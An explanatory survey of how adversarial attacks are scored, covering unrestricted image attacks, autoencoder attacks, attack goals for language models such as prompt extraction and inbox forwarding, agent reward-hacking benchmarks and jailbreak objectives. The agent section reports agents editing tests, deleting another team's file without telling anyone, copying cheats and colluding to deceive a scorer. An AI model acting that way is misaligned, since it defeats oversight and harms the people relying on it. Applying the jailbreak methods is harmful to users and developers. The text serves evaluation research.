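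The choice of distortions affects the conclusions. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training as a stronger baseline than L∞ training because it gives a higher average accuracy across the eight attacks (UA2), 13.9% against 10.0%. Under JPEG, the L2-trained network keeps 39.7% accuracy and the L∞-trained one 6.9%. Over the other seven attacks, the averages are 10.2% and 10.4%, so JPEG accounts for the whole advantage. Dropping the kaleidoscope attack would likewise put the L∞-trained transformer ahead of DINOv2. On CIFAR-10, L2 training led by about four points with the standard training set, but the two methods were level when the networks trained on a set of generated images a thousand times larger.

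Publishing the list of attacks also makes them less unforeseen, because a developer who never trains on the eight attacks can still try twenty defences and keep the one with the best UA2. Developers can tune on the eleven spare distortions instead, but the benchmark provides no way to check that they do.

Only high scores depend on the held-out argument. A network that fails under optimised snow fails whether or not snow belonged on the list, and the damage from large L∞ training budgets is real for the six attacks that Kang and colleagues measured. Even a high score on held-out attacks may guarantee little. The perceptually trained network kept 32.5% accuracy against five attacks it had never trained on, more than twice as much as any rival in that comparison, but only 2.4% when Laidlaw and colleagues ran their Lagrangian attack on it.

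## If any input is allowed, how do we know the model is wrong?

Tests that add fog, snow or warping start from a photograph with a known label, and the tester assumes that the label still holds after the change. An attacker who may submit any image doesn't need to start from a photograph. An image made without one comes with no label, so someone has to establish what it shows before calling the model's answer wrong.

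Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, give a definition. If $f(x)$ is the class that the model predicts and $o(x)$ is the class that people would choose, the unrestricted adversarial examples are

$$\{x\in\mathcal{O}:\ f(x)\neq o(x)\}$$

where $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of images that people can label.

Researchers disagree about what belongs in $\mathcal{O}$. Song and colleagues include only images that look realistic. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (Dunn, Pouget and colleagues, 2019) includes any image with a recognisable class, so an odd-looking 4 counts if people can read it.

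Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, estimated what fraction of the image space a norm-ball test covers. They drew an L∞ ball of 16/255 around each of 40,152 ImageNet test images. By their formula, these balls contain about one in $10^{47,000}$ of all possible images of that size (the paper prints $10^{4494}$, which looks like an arithmetic slip). But almost all possible images are static, so the fraction doesn't measure how many recognisable pictures the test leaves out.

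### Bird or bicycle

Brown and colleagues proposed a contest with only two classes, birds and bicycles. Attackers could submit any image and had full access to the defending model, including its code and weights. The model could answer "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. It lost if it even once answered "bird" for an image that every human labeller called a bicycle, or the reverse.

This demand is easier to meet than it sounds because the model may abstain. It does not have to recognise every strange bicycle an attacker can devise, as long as it declines to answer when it would be wrong. To rule out models that always abstain, the organisers required correct answers on at least 80% of a private set of ordinary images. The first defence to survive 90 days of attacks would win half the prize pool.

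We can call a model's confident answer a mistake only if the image has one right answer. If a bird is sitting on a bicycle, neither "bird" nor "bicycle" is clearly wrong. At least three labellers therefore had to say that the image definitely contained one of the objects and definitely did not contain the other. The object had to fill at least half of the picture, with no part hidden or cut off. It also had to be real rather than a toy or a painting, although a photorealistic rendering was allowed.

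Unanimity matters because one bad label can decide the contest. Suppose an image is so blurred that each labeller has an even chance of calling it a bicycle. A majority of five labellers would call it a bicycle half the time, while three labellers would all do so one time in eight. A team could submit ten images a day, and if all ten were like this, it would have a 74% chance of getting at least one past the three labellers. The organisers' instructions make this less likely, because labellers may answer "definitely" only if they are confident that nobody would disagree. Defenders could also appeal.

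These rules make a proven error very hard to dispute, but they leave out many errors that matter. For example, an image of a bicycle half hidden behind a parked car is not a valid entry, although a self-driving car has to recognise the bicycle.

The contest itself appears never to have opened. Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* invited entries in September 2018, starting with a warm-up against three fixed attacks. Two searched norm balls and the third rotated and shifted the image. In the contest's code repository, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, an ordinary ImageNet network scores 92.2% on the rotated and shifted images but only 1.6% on the L∞ images. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a model that scored 100% on every test.

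A perfect score in the warm-up is weak evidence of robustness. Brown and colleagues had built a worthless defence that stopped both norm-ball attacks by adding random noise to the image and hiding the model's confidence. They expected such tricks to fail once attackers could respond to them. In April 2020, the organisers were still checking Qin and Uesato's entry and preparing to launch the full contest, according to the copy of the project page in Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*. The code was last changed on 17 September 2020, according to the project's entry in Good First Issue's *unrestricted adversarial examples*, updated in December 2025.

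### Searching an image generator

Song and colleagues needed a supply of new images with probable labels, and they got it from a generative adversarial network. Its generator $g$ takes a class $y$ and a list of $m$ random numbers $z$, called the latent code, and produces an image $g(z,y)$. Changing $z$ gives a different image of the same class, such as a 7 with another slant. The attack searches over $z$ for an image that the model misclassifies, by minimising

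$$-\log p_t\big(g(z,y)\big)+\frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\big(|z_i-z_i^0|-\epsilon,\,0\big)-\lambda_2\log c_y\big(g(z,y)\big)$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability that the attacked model assigns to the target class $t$, so the first term pushes the search towards images the model puts in that class. The second term adds a penalty if the code moves more than ε from its random starting point $z^0$. Without this penalty, every search might end at the same image. The last term uses $c$, a separate classifier trained along with the generator, to keep the image in its intended class. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ balance the terms.

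The classifier $c$ guides the search, but people decide whether the attack has succeeded. Song and colleagues showed each image to five crowd workers and took their majority vote as the true label. The workers could pick any class or "N/A". On ordinary MNIST digits, the majority vote matched the official label 99.6% of the time.

Song and colleagues then attacked two MNIST classifiers with certified defences. For at least 65.0% of digits on the first and 94.2% on the second, a proof guaranteed that no change of up to 0.1 per pixel could cause an error. They generated 1,000 misclassified images per digit, and the workers confirmed the intended label for 86.6% of the images on the first classifier and 88.8% on the second.

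The proofs remain correct because the generated digits lie outside the L∞ balls the proofs cover. Dunn and colleagues chose ten digits from their own generator that looked like training images and checked their distances. The smallest L∞ distance to any training image was 0.838, more than eight times the certified budget.

Song and colleagues kept only images that the model misclassified, and 88.8% of those really showed the intended digit. The percentage is therefore not the model's failure rate, and it can't be compared directly with the 5.8% of digits that had no certificate. It does prove that the model makes thousands of errors on legible digits, but it doesn't measure how often the model would make them on digits from another source.

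Keeping only the misclassified images also concentrates the generator's mistakes. Suppose a generator draws 1,000 images that should all show a 1, but 20 of them look like a 7. The model correctly classifies those 20 as 7s and misclassifies 10 of the genuine 1s. The attack keeps the 30 images for which the model's output differs from the intended label, so two thirds of the supposed model errors are generator errors, even though the generator is right 98% of the time. In Song and colleagues' results, the label was least reliable for the digit 1, where workers confirmed only 48.3% and 57.3% of the images.

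Dunn and colleagues measured this effect. When they took images from an ordinary generator and kept those that a certified classifier misclassified, people confirmed the intended label for 66%. Retraining the generator to produce errors raised that share to 80%. The retraining had two conflicting goals, to make the images realistic and to make the classifier fail. When the second goal dominated, almost every image fooled the classifier, but the images looked unrealistic and their true labels could change.

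Other classifiers give some independent support for the workers' labels. Song and colleagues selected the images that had fooled Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier and whose labels the workers had confirmed. A network of the same design but without adversarial training classified 95.1% of them correctly. The images were therefore mostly clear digits, and many of the errors were specific to one model.

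Training a classifier on the generated images did not protect it from new ones. Dunn and colleagues repeatedly added 80,000 generated images to the classifier's training data, trained it until it got nearly all of them right, and retrained the generator. Even after 30 rounds, the new generator's images fooled the classifier more than 80% of the time, although this figure is based on the intended labels, not human ones.

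Newer attacks often use diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears. *ScoreAdv* (2025) nudges the picture towards the target class after each step, using the gradient of the attacked model. The pictures can be far more detailed than Song and colleagues' digits, but the tester still needs to know what they show.

### SCOOTER

Many unrestricted attacks alter an existing photograph instead of drawing a new one, and the papers that propose them often say that people can't tell. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, tested that claim. Their definition starts from a photograph $x$ with one correct label, which the model gets right, and an altered version $x'$ whose changes no pixel norm limits. The altered version is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

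- **Semantic preservation:** the label that most people give $x'$ is the one that most people give $x$.
- **Attack success:** the model gives $x'$ a different label from the one people give it.
- **Δ-imperceptibility:** people's average ratings of how real the images look differ by at most Δ, or $|\mathbb{E}[R(x')]-\mathbb{E}[R(x)]|\le\Delta$.

The definition leaves out Song and colleagues' images, which have no original. Its last condition also doesn't fit the other two very well, because it uses ratings averaged over many images and so describes an attack as a whole. A single image can meet the other two by keeping its label and fooling a model.

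Fazlija and colleagues recruited 346 people who passed tests of colour vision, comprehension and attention. Each person rated 50 ordinary ImageNet photographs and 50 images altered by one attack, on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). All the altered images had fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The researchers also asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, to rate the images on the same scale.

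| Attack | Success against the network | Average human rating, altered images | Average human rating, real images | Altered images that GPT-4o rated as modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv (colour) | 14.2% | −1.06 | +0.92 | 89.1% |
| cAdv (colour) | 30.8% | −1.67 | +0.92 | 90.2% |
| Natural Color Fool (colour) | 92.2% | −1.69 | +1.03 | 94.7% |
| DiffAttack (diffusion) | 45.2% | −1.39 | +1.00 | 88.7% |
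| AdvPP (diffusion) | 8.1% | −0.52 | +0.59 | 29.5% |
| ACA (diffusion) | 42.8% | −1.16 | +0.72 | 61.4% |

None of the six attacks was imperceptible. Fazlija and colleagues set Δ at 0.2 because the average rating of real photographs varied by about that much between random groups of 50 participants. They then used an equivalence test, which assumes that the average ratings of real and attacked images differ by more than 0.2 unless the data rule this out. An ordinary test for a difference couldn't show that an attack was imperceptible, because a small study can miss a difference that exists. A small study can also fail an equivalence test when people didn't notice the changes, but the gaps here range from 1.1 to 2.7 points, which leaves little doubt that they did.

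GPT-4o reliably flagged the images from four of the attacks but missed most of those from AdvPP, which people also found hardest to spot. It wrongly flagged few real photographs, so it could serve as a first check, costing about $5 per attack instead of £215 for a human study. But it could not replace the human study, because a tester who relied on it would have judged AdvPP's images far more convincing than people did.

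Two features of the study made the changes easier to notice. The participants knew that they were looking for modified images, unlike someone scrolling past a picture. The network had also trained on small L∞ changes, so an attack had to alter the image more to fool it. Fazlija and colleagues chose such a network to represent a model that someone has tried to defend. They suggest that its training is one reason why the colour changes were more prominent than in the examples from the attacks' original papers.

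### Noticing the change and keeping the label

SCOOTER had participants rate whether an image looked modified but didn't ask them what it showed, so it tests imperceptibility and assumes semantic preservation. An image can have either property without the other. If someone tints a photograph of a bicycle bright red, people can see the tint but still recognize the bicycle, so a model that answers "bird" is wrong. If a generator that should draw a 1 draws a convincing 7, people won't suspect anything, but a model that answers "7" is right.

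People can often tell that an image is generated and still agree with its intended label. Song and colleagues showed workers a generated digit beside a real one and asked which was generated. Workers chose correctly 76.8% of the time for images that attacked one certified classifier and 78.2% for images that attacked the other, where guessing would give 50%. Workers had confirmed 86.6% and 88.8% of the labels for these same attacks. Dunn and colleagues asked workers to find the one generated digit among ten images. They succeeded about half the time, where guessing would give 10%, and 80% of the intended labels were confirmed.

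An attack that people notice can still reveal a real error in the model. Whether they notice matters for a different claim, that the attack would get past a human inspector. Some attackers, such as people who pirate boxing matches, don't need to hide anything. If a paper calls its changes to images imperceptible when they aren't, it is wrong about what people can see, but its claim about the model can still be true as long as the changes don't alter the images' correct labels.

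Whether the original labels still fit SCOOTER's images probably varies by attack. SemanticAdv changes only hue and saturation, which leaves most objects easy to recognise. ACA produces what Fazlija and colleagues describe as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals, often with the main object drawn abstractly, so its labels are more doubtful. Changing only the colour can also make a label doubtful. In one of the paper's examples, Natural Color Fool gave a photographed green lizard an unrealistic red colouring. "Green lizard" is an ImageNet class, and so are several other lizards, so people might no longer choose the original label.

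*Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2021 contest that combined judgments of meaning and visual quality into a single score. Five people compared each successful image with its original. The image scored nothing if most of them said that its meaning had changed, and otherwise it earned points for visual quality. The runner-up had the lowest success rates of the top five teams in both preliminary stages, but most of its images looked good. This scoring suits a search for attacks that are effective and look good. It is less suitable for counting a model's errors, because an ugly picture of an unmistakable bicycle earns fewer points than a pretty one, although the model is equally wrong about both. The winning team ran an ordinary L∞ attack, even though the contest allowed other kinds of changes, and chose a budget between 4/255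 and 64/255 for each image.

Asking people for the label is harder on ImageNet than on the datasets where researchers have done it most carefully. Song and colleagues chose digits and a two-way classification of faces because they expected workers to find even CIFAR-10's ten classes more ambiguous, and Brown and colleagues restricted their contest to birds and bicycles. ImageNet has a thousand classes, including many breeds of dog, so most people could not pick the right label even for an unaltered photograph. A tester can get around this by showing people the original and asking whether the altered image still shows the same thing, as Chen and colleagues did, but this does not work for an image made from scratch, which has no original.

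## What can an attack aim for when the system generates?

A classifier picks one label from a fixed list, so once people agree on what an image shows, every other label is a mistake. A system that generates pictures or text has no such list. Many different pictures would satisfy a request for a dog on a beach, and a bad one might leave out the dog or give it six legs. An agent, a language model that carries out a task through a series of actions, can also reach the right result by unacceptable means. So the tester has to decide what counts as a failure before searching for one.

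### Three ways to attack an autoencoder

In *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*, Kos, Fischer and Song (2017) attacked variational autoencoders (VAEs). In a VAE, an encoder network compresses an image $x$ into a short list of numbers, the latent code $z$, and a decoder network turns the code back into an image, the reconstruction $\hat x$. For MNIST digits, the code had 50 numbers for each 784-pixel image. Training rewards accurate reconstructions and keeps the codes close to a simple random distribution, so that similar codes give similar images.

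In one threat model, two people share a variational autoencoder (VAE) and save bandwidth by sending each other only the codes for their images. The attacker can't alter the messages but can offer the sender a picture. The picture looks like a kitten, but the receiver's decoder turns its code into an image of a request to send money to the attacker's account.

To make such a picture $x^*$ from an ordinary one, Kos and colleagues minimise

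$$\lambda\,\|x^*-x\|_2+\mathcal L(x^*)$$

There is no fixed perturbation budget. The first term penalises large changes, and λ sets the size of the penalty. For the second term, they try three objectives:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{classifier}}=-\log p_t\big(\text{enc}(x^*)\big)$$

$$\mathcal L_{\text{VAE}}=D_{\text{KL}}\big[q(z|x^*)\,\|\,p(z)\big]+H(\hat x_t,\hat x^*)$$

$$\mathcal L_{\text{latent}}=\big\|z_t-\text{enc}(x^*)\big\|_2$$

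The first uses an extra classifier that the attacker trains to predict the digit from the latent code, and $p_t$ is the probability it gives to the target class $t$. The second is the VAE's training loss, except that it compares the reconstruction $\hat x^*$ with the reconstruction $\hat x_t$ of a target image, using the cross-entropy $H$ between their pixels. Its other term keeps the distribution of codes $q$ near the simple distribution $p$. The third moves the code towards the target image's code, $z_t$, without using the output.

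Fooling the classifier may not be enough, as an invented example with two-number codes shows. Suppose 7s have codes near (0, 0), 0s have codes near (2, 0), and the classifier outputs "0" whenever the first number is above 1. An attack that moves a 7's code to (1.1, 3) fools the classifier. But no training image had a code near that point, so the decoder may well produce a smudge. The latent objective would penalize this move because it increases the distance to (2, 0) from 2 to about 3.1.

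### Scoring with and without the target

To score thousands of attacks, Kos and colleagues passed each reconstruction through the encoder again and let the classifier name the digit. If $y_i$ is the original digit and $\hat y_i$ the one the classifier names, the two success rates are

$$\text{AS}_{\text{ignore-target}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb 1[\hat y_i\neq y_i],\qquad \text{AS}_{\text{target}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb 1[\hat y_i=t]$$

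The table averages the MNIST results over the nine other digits. In each cell, the first figure counts successful attacks whether or not they produce the target digit, and the second counts only those that do. The second can't exceed the first because the results exclude images that already show the target digit.

| Objective | Target 0 | Target 4 | Target 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fool the classifier | 86% / 75% | 76% / 0% | 22% / 4% |
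| Match a target reconstruction | 100% / 100% | 92% / 76% | 99% / 97% |
| Match a target code | 100% / 100% | 97% / 91% | 89% / 0% |

When the first attack targeted the digit 4, it fooled the classifier every time, but none of the reconstructions counted as a 4, and most looked like a 5. A tester who checked only the classifier's output on the altered input would have recorded a 100% success rate.

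In the latent attack targeting 8, every reconstruction changed class for eight of the nine original digits, but none became an 8. For the ninth digit, 0, no reconstruction changed class. This would happen if the classifier labeled every reconstruction a 0. The attack had used the code of one random 8, which may have been a bad choice. When Kos and colleagues instead used the average code of all the 8s, about two thirds of the attacks reached the target.

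The right score depends on the threat model. The attacker who wants a payment request gains nothing if the kitten comes out as a blur or a horse, so only outputs that match the target count as successes. Someone who stores surveillance video as latent codes needs faithful reconstructions, so any change of content is a failure. As with classifiers, a developer who claims that a system is robust should report the score that ignores the target.

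Accepting any error makes the attack's goal easier to reach but doesn't give the attack a good objective. Kos and colleagues also tried pushing the code as far as possible from the original. That distance can grow without limit, and the attack usually failed to produce a reasonable adversarial example.

No objective was best on every dataset. On photographs of house numbers, about 85 of 100 reconstructions were convincing zeros under the latent objective, compared with about five under the reconstruction objective. The latent attack also made larger changes (an average L2 size of 2.80, against 2.36), which may explain a little of the gap. On faces, the reconstruction objective gave better results with slightly smaller changes. Faces have no natural classes, so Kos and colleagues judged those results by eye. For MNIST, they also report a comparison of the two attacks on the same target images,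 but the success rates match to two decimal places for all 90 pairs of digits, probably because one table was printed twice.

The altered input also needs checking, because if it looks like a 0, a reconstruction that shows a 0 is correct. On MNIST, the average changes had L2 sizes between 2.96 and 3.68, larger than the distance of 2.83 between the closest 4 and 9 in Goodfellow's lecture. Of twelve altered house numbers that Kos and colleagues inspected, the model reconstructed eleven as the target digit, 0. But two of the twelve altered inputs looked like zeros, and two more could pass for either the original digit or a 0.

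### Goals for language models

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Early automated attacks on chat models mostly aimed to get past the training that makes the models refuse harmful requests. In *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything*, Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024) argued that this aim was too narrow and set out a wider range of goals. The last two columns of the table below show which checks can be used for each goal.

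| Goal | Example | What a program can check | What needs a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data extraction | The model repeats its hidden instructions | Overlap with the hidden text | Whether a paraphrase gives the secret away |
| Misdirection | The model gives the user an attacker's link, or promises a refund | Whether the link appears | Whether the answer amounts to a promise |
| Denial of service | The model keeps writing and ties up the hardware | The number of tokens | Nothing, once the tester has set a limit |
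| Loss of control | An email assistant forwards the whole inbox to a stranger | Whether the emails went out | Whether the user wanted that |
| Harmful content | The model helps with a dangerous request | At most, whether certain words appear | Whether the answer really helps |

Geiping and colleagues fit these goals into one general form:

$$\min_{x\in X}\ \mathbb E_{c_S,\,c_E,\,t}\big[\mathcal L(c_S\oplus x\oplus c_E\oplus t)\big]$$

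Here $x$ is the string of tokens that the attacker controls, $c_S$ and $c_E$ are the text before and after it, $t$ is the target answer, and ⊕ denotes concatenation. The region $X$ might allow only ordinary keyboard characters, or only Chinese ones. The usual loss is low when the model gives the target tokens a high probability. Averaging over contexts makes the attack general. For data extraction, the hidden instructions are both part of the context and the target, so one string has to work for many secrets.

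Their simplest test used a fixed sequence of random numbers as a harmless target. Llama 2, a chat model that Meta released in 2023, had essentially no chance of answering an ordinary message with that sequence. After a search over 256 tokens, the smallest version of the model produced it every time, and the largest version behaved similarly. Models aren't trained to refuse to write numbers, so this test measures how far an attacker can control the output, separately from how well refusals work.

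For any goal with a known target text, Geiping and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each attack and measured how much of the target appeared in each. Their attack success rate is the average overlap, so it can differ from the share of attempts that succeed. An attack that reveals half of the hidden instructions every time scores 50%, and so does one that reveals all of them half the time. Half of a link's address is useless to the attacker, but half of a hidden password list could do real damage.

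Scoring an attack by whether the output contains the target text also ignores whatever comes after that text. In one test the target was a short insult. An attack on the middle-sized Llama 2 scored 43%, and in the published example the model followed the insult by saying that this was a safe and respectful space. An attack on the smallest version scored 100%, although in the example the model went on to apologize and refuse. Both examples count as successes if the attacker only wanted the model to produce the insult. If the target had been the opening words of a harmful answer, a refusal straight afterwards would have made the score misleading. Tests for harmful content therefore need to assess the meaning of the whole answer.

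A search for a target text can also succeed too easily. Geiping and colleagues cite a proof by Wolf and colleagues that, under some assumptions, a long enough prompt can bring out any behaviour to which a model gives a non-zero probability. In the insult test, one short attack scored 27%, while several longer ones scored 100%. Such a result therefore means little unless the tester also states the maximum attack length.

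### When an agent cheats

An agent's failure may not show in its final output. An agent told to make a program pass its tests can repair the program or edit the tests, and an automatic check gives the same result in both cases. Editing the tests is an example of what researchers call reward hacking, where an agent satisfies the check without doing the task. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports finding reward hacking in all of AISI's capability evaluations. An evaluation that looks only at the result would count some runs with reward hacking as evidence of skill.

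The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. It counts a run as a failure when the agent cheats, and its score is the share of such runs, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the design. The scenarios come from 11 environments, and the agent attempts each variant five times. An agent can cheat by tampering with the scorer, by reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or by crossing a boundary it should respect. One agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

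Cheating rates for the 20 models ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, Google's newer Gemini 4 models in 8.0% to 19.5%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. The differences between the best models are uncertain, since the interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but the gap between them and the worst models is far too large for chance to explain.

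Even a low rate of cheating can matter once agents are deployed. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's argument that the rate should be very close to zero because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. At 0.8% per opportunity, an agent that meets 100 independent opportunities has a 55% chance of cheating at least once. This estimate assumes that everyday work is as tempting as the test scenarios, which nobody has shown.

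The ranking changes when the tester looks for a different failure. The tracker also measures indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a web page. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives attack success rates of 2.3% and 2.5% for two Gemini 4 models, 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Google's newest models were among the strongest on this test, although they cheated more often than the best OpenAI and Anthropic models. A buyer whose agents read strangers' emails might reasonably choose a different model than a buyer whose agents work unsupervised on internal code.

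### What a list of scenarios leaves out

Gray Swan's cheating test samples an agent's behaviour in prewritten situations and does not search for the one most likely to make the agent cheat. It resembles testing with the random snow in ImageNet-UA, which caused far fewer errors than optimised snow. No one knows whether a search over scenarios would have such a large effect on agents, but a low average rate of cheating doesn't rule it out.

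The average can also hide a serious weakness. An agent that cheats every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 scores 4%, the same as an agent that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. The first agent has a specific fault that an attacker could trigger at will. Gray Swan also publishes the results for each environment, which can help to tell the two agents apart.

A test of a single agent does not measure the influence of other agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six leading models, and varied what they could see of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate do so. When the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, and most agents still copied it when it was labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44%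 of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

The effect carried over to new tasks. When Vaid gave agents a new problem with an empty record, 70% of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, against 32% of those that had seen an empty record. An agent's history is therefore part of the input, and a test that starts every run afresh leaves it out. This also matters outside experiments. According to Faisal, in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have worked in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive a benchmark's scorer.

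IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports results from CheatBench, a test by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated least among the models tested by October 2026, at 11%, compared with 4.1% in Gray Swan's test. The next best model, Muse Spark 1.3, had a rate of 39%. Both figures for Opus 5.5 could be right, because the rate depends on which temptations the designers include and what they count as cheating. Plainly asking the agent to do its own work also sometimes reduces cheating.

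Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. This avoids a weakness of ImageNet-UA, whose list of attacks is public, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether each scenario is fair. Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for the public tests itself, keeps editorial control and follows a published policy on conflicts of interest. The policy matters because Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI labs.

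Testers also have to decide whether an agent cheated in a given run. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three methods on programming problems: extra tests that the agent never sees, a language model acting as judge, and a check for edited test files. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the extra tests added very little. Efroni (2026) is more sceptical of judges, human or machine. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* instead plants opportunities to cheat, and a program can detect when an agent takes one. This check is reliable for the planted cheats but could miss others that an agent invents.

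## How can a test score what a language model's answer means?

A test for harmful content has to assess the meaning of the whole answer, but a search needs an objective that it can compute for every candidate prompt, so most automated attacks use a surrogate. They choose one phrase in which the model agrees to help, and maximise the probability that the answer opens with it. If $X$ is the region of allowed prompts and $t$ is the fixed phrase, the objective is

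$$\max_{x\in X}\ P(t\mid x)$$

A language model generates each token based on the ones before it, so an answer that begins by agreeing will often go on to comply. The probability of an agreeing opening phrase is easy to compute, because it is the product of the probabilities of the phrase's tokens, and its gradient can guide the search.

An answer that starts with the fixed opening can still be harmless. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on Gemma 1.1 7B, a small Google model from 2024, that raised the probability of that opening above 60%, but the model then completed the answer harmlessly. Geisler and colleagues call the attack's objective inconsistent, in the sense that Tramèr and colleagues used for classifier attacks.

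Harmful answers can also begin in other ways. During one attack on Llama 3 8B, the model's most likely answer became harmful after 17 steps. After that, the fixed opening became less likely, while randomly sampled answers became more harmful.

The phrase can be a poor choice. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* that the usual phrases follow a rigid pattern that many modern models would hardly ever write, so it is hard to find a prompt that produces them. Because this objective is common, developers are also likely to train their models against it first. A low success rate may then show only that the model avoids the phrase.

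### Scoring the answers a model would give

Geisler and colleagues instead sample the model's own answers and have a judge score them. If $R(y,x)$ is the judge's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, from 0 for harmless to 1 for harmful, the objective is the expected score:

$$\max_{x\in X}\ \mathbb E_{y\sim P(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(y,x)\big]$$

They describe this objective as adaptive, distributional and semantic. It is adaptive because the answers come from the model under attack, so the search can target whatever harmful wording that model tends to produce. It is distributional because every possible answer counts in proportion to its probability. It is semantic because the judge scores the content of the answer, regardless of wording. With a different judge, the same objective could test for false statements or for knowledge that a developer has tried to remove from a model.

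The expected score has a simple meaning if the judge is calibrated, which here means that its score for an answer equals the probability that the answer is harmful. In that case

$$\mathbb E\big[R(y,x)\big]=\sum_y P(y\mid x)\,P(\text{harmful}\mid y,x)=\sum_y P(\text{harmful},y\mid x)=P(\text{harmful}\mid x)$$

Each term in the first sum is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ and the answer is harmful. Adding these terms over all possible answers gives the prompt's query risk, which is the probability that a randomly sampled answer is harmful.

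The two objectives can rank prompts in opposite orders. Here are two invented prompts:

| | Probability of the fixed opening | Probability of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| Prompt B | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The fixed-phrase objective ranks A six times as high as B, while the expected score from a calibrated judge ranks B thirty times as high as A. The phrase opens 60% of the answers to A, but only 1% of all answers to A are harmful, so at most one in sixty of those that open with the phrase can be harmful. For B, 30% of answers are harmful and only 10% open with the phrase, so at least two thirds of the harmful answers must open in some other way. A tester who used the fixed phrase would keep A and might well record the model as robust.

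### From the expected score to four answers

Nobody can sum over every possible answer, so Geisler and colleagues use up to four at each step. These are the fixed opening with a continuation, the model's most likely answer, one random answer, and the most likely harmful answer found so far. Leaving out some adjustments, the search then maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[R_i-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne i}R_j\Big]\log P(y_i\mid x)$$

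where $R_i$ is the score of answer $y_i$ and $K$ is the number of answers. Each answer's weight is its own score minus the average score of the others. If three answers score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, their weights are 0.75, −0.3 and −0.45, so the search tries to make the first answer more likely and the other two less likely.

The four answers are not a fair sample of what the model would write, so this sum does not estimate query risk. Geisler and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't strictly consistent either, since the answers and their weights change from step to step. In their tests on Llama 3 8B, the fixed opening alone gave a success rate of 35%, and adding a random answer gave 36%. Including a harmful answer found earlier raised the rate to 56%, and including the most likely answer as well raised it to 73%. Most of the improvement therefore came from reusing harmful answers and steering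 the model's most likely answer, with little or none from the random sample.

### The same search with a new objective

To isolate the effect of the objective, Geisler and colleagues kept the search method and the number of steps the same. They ran Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a standard automated attack from 2023, on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark with its own judge. An attack succeeded if the judge flagged the model's most likely answer. The models were small and dated from 2023 and 2024.

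| Model | Fixed phrase | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breaker | 2% | 23% |

A circuit breaker is a defence that trains a model to produce incoherent text when it would otherwise produce something harmful. It looks almost unbreakable when tested with the fixed phrase, but testing with the new objective shows that it is easier to break than that.

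Geisler and colleagues' main result for the circuit breaker is that the attack success rate rose from 2% to 50%, but the two figures are not directly comparable. For the 50% figure, they replaced the fixed opening with a harmful answer that the undefended Llama 3 8B had already given, and counted only the requests for which they had such an answer. With the original opening and without that selection, the rate rose from 2% to 23%. The defended model also often began to stutter late in its answers, so some of the successes may be of little use.

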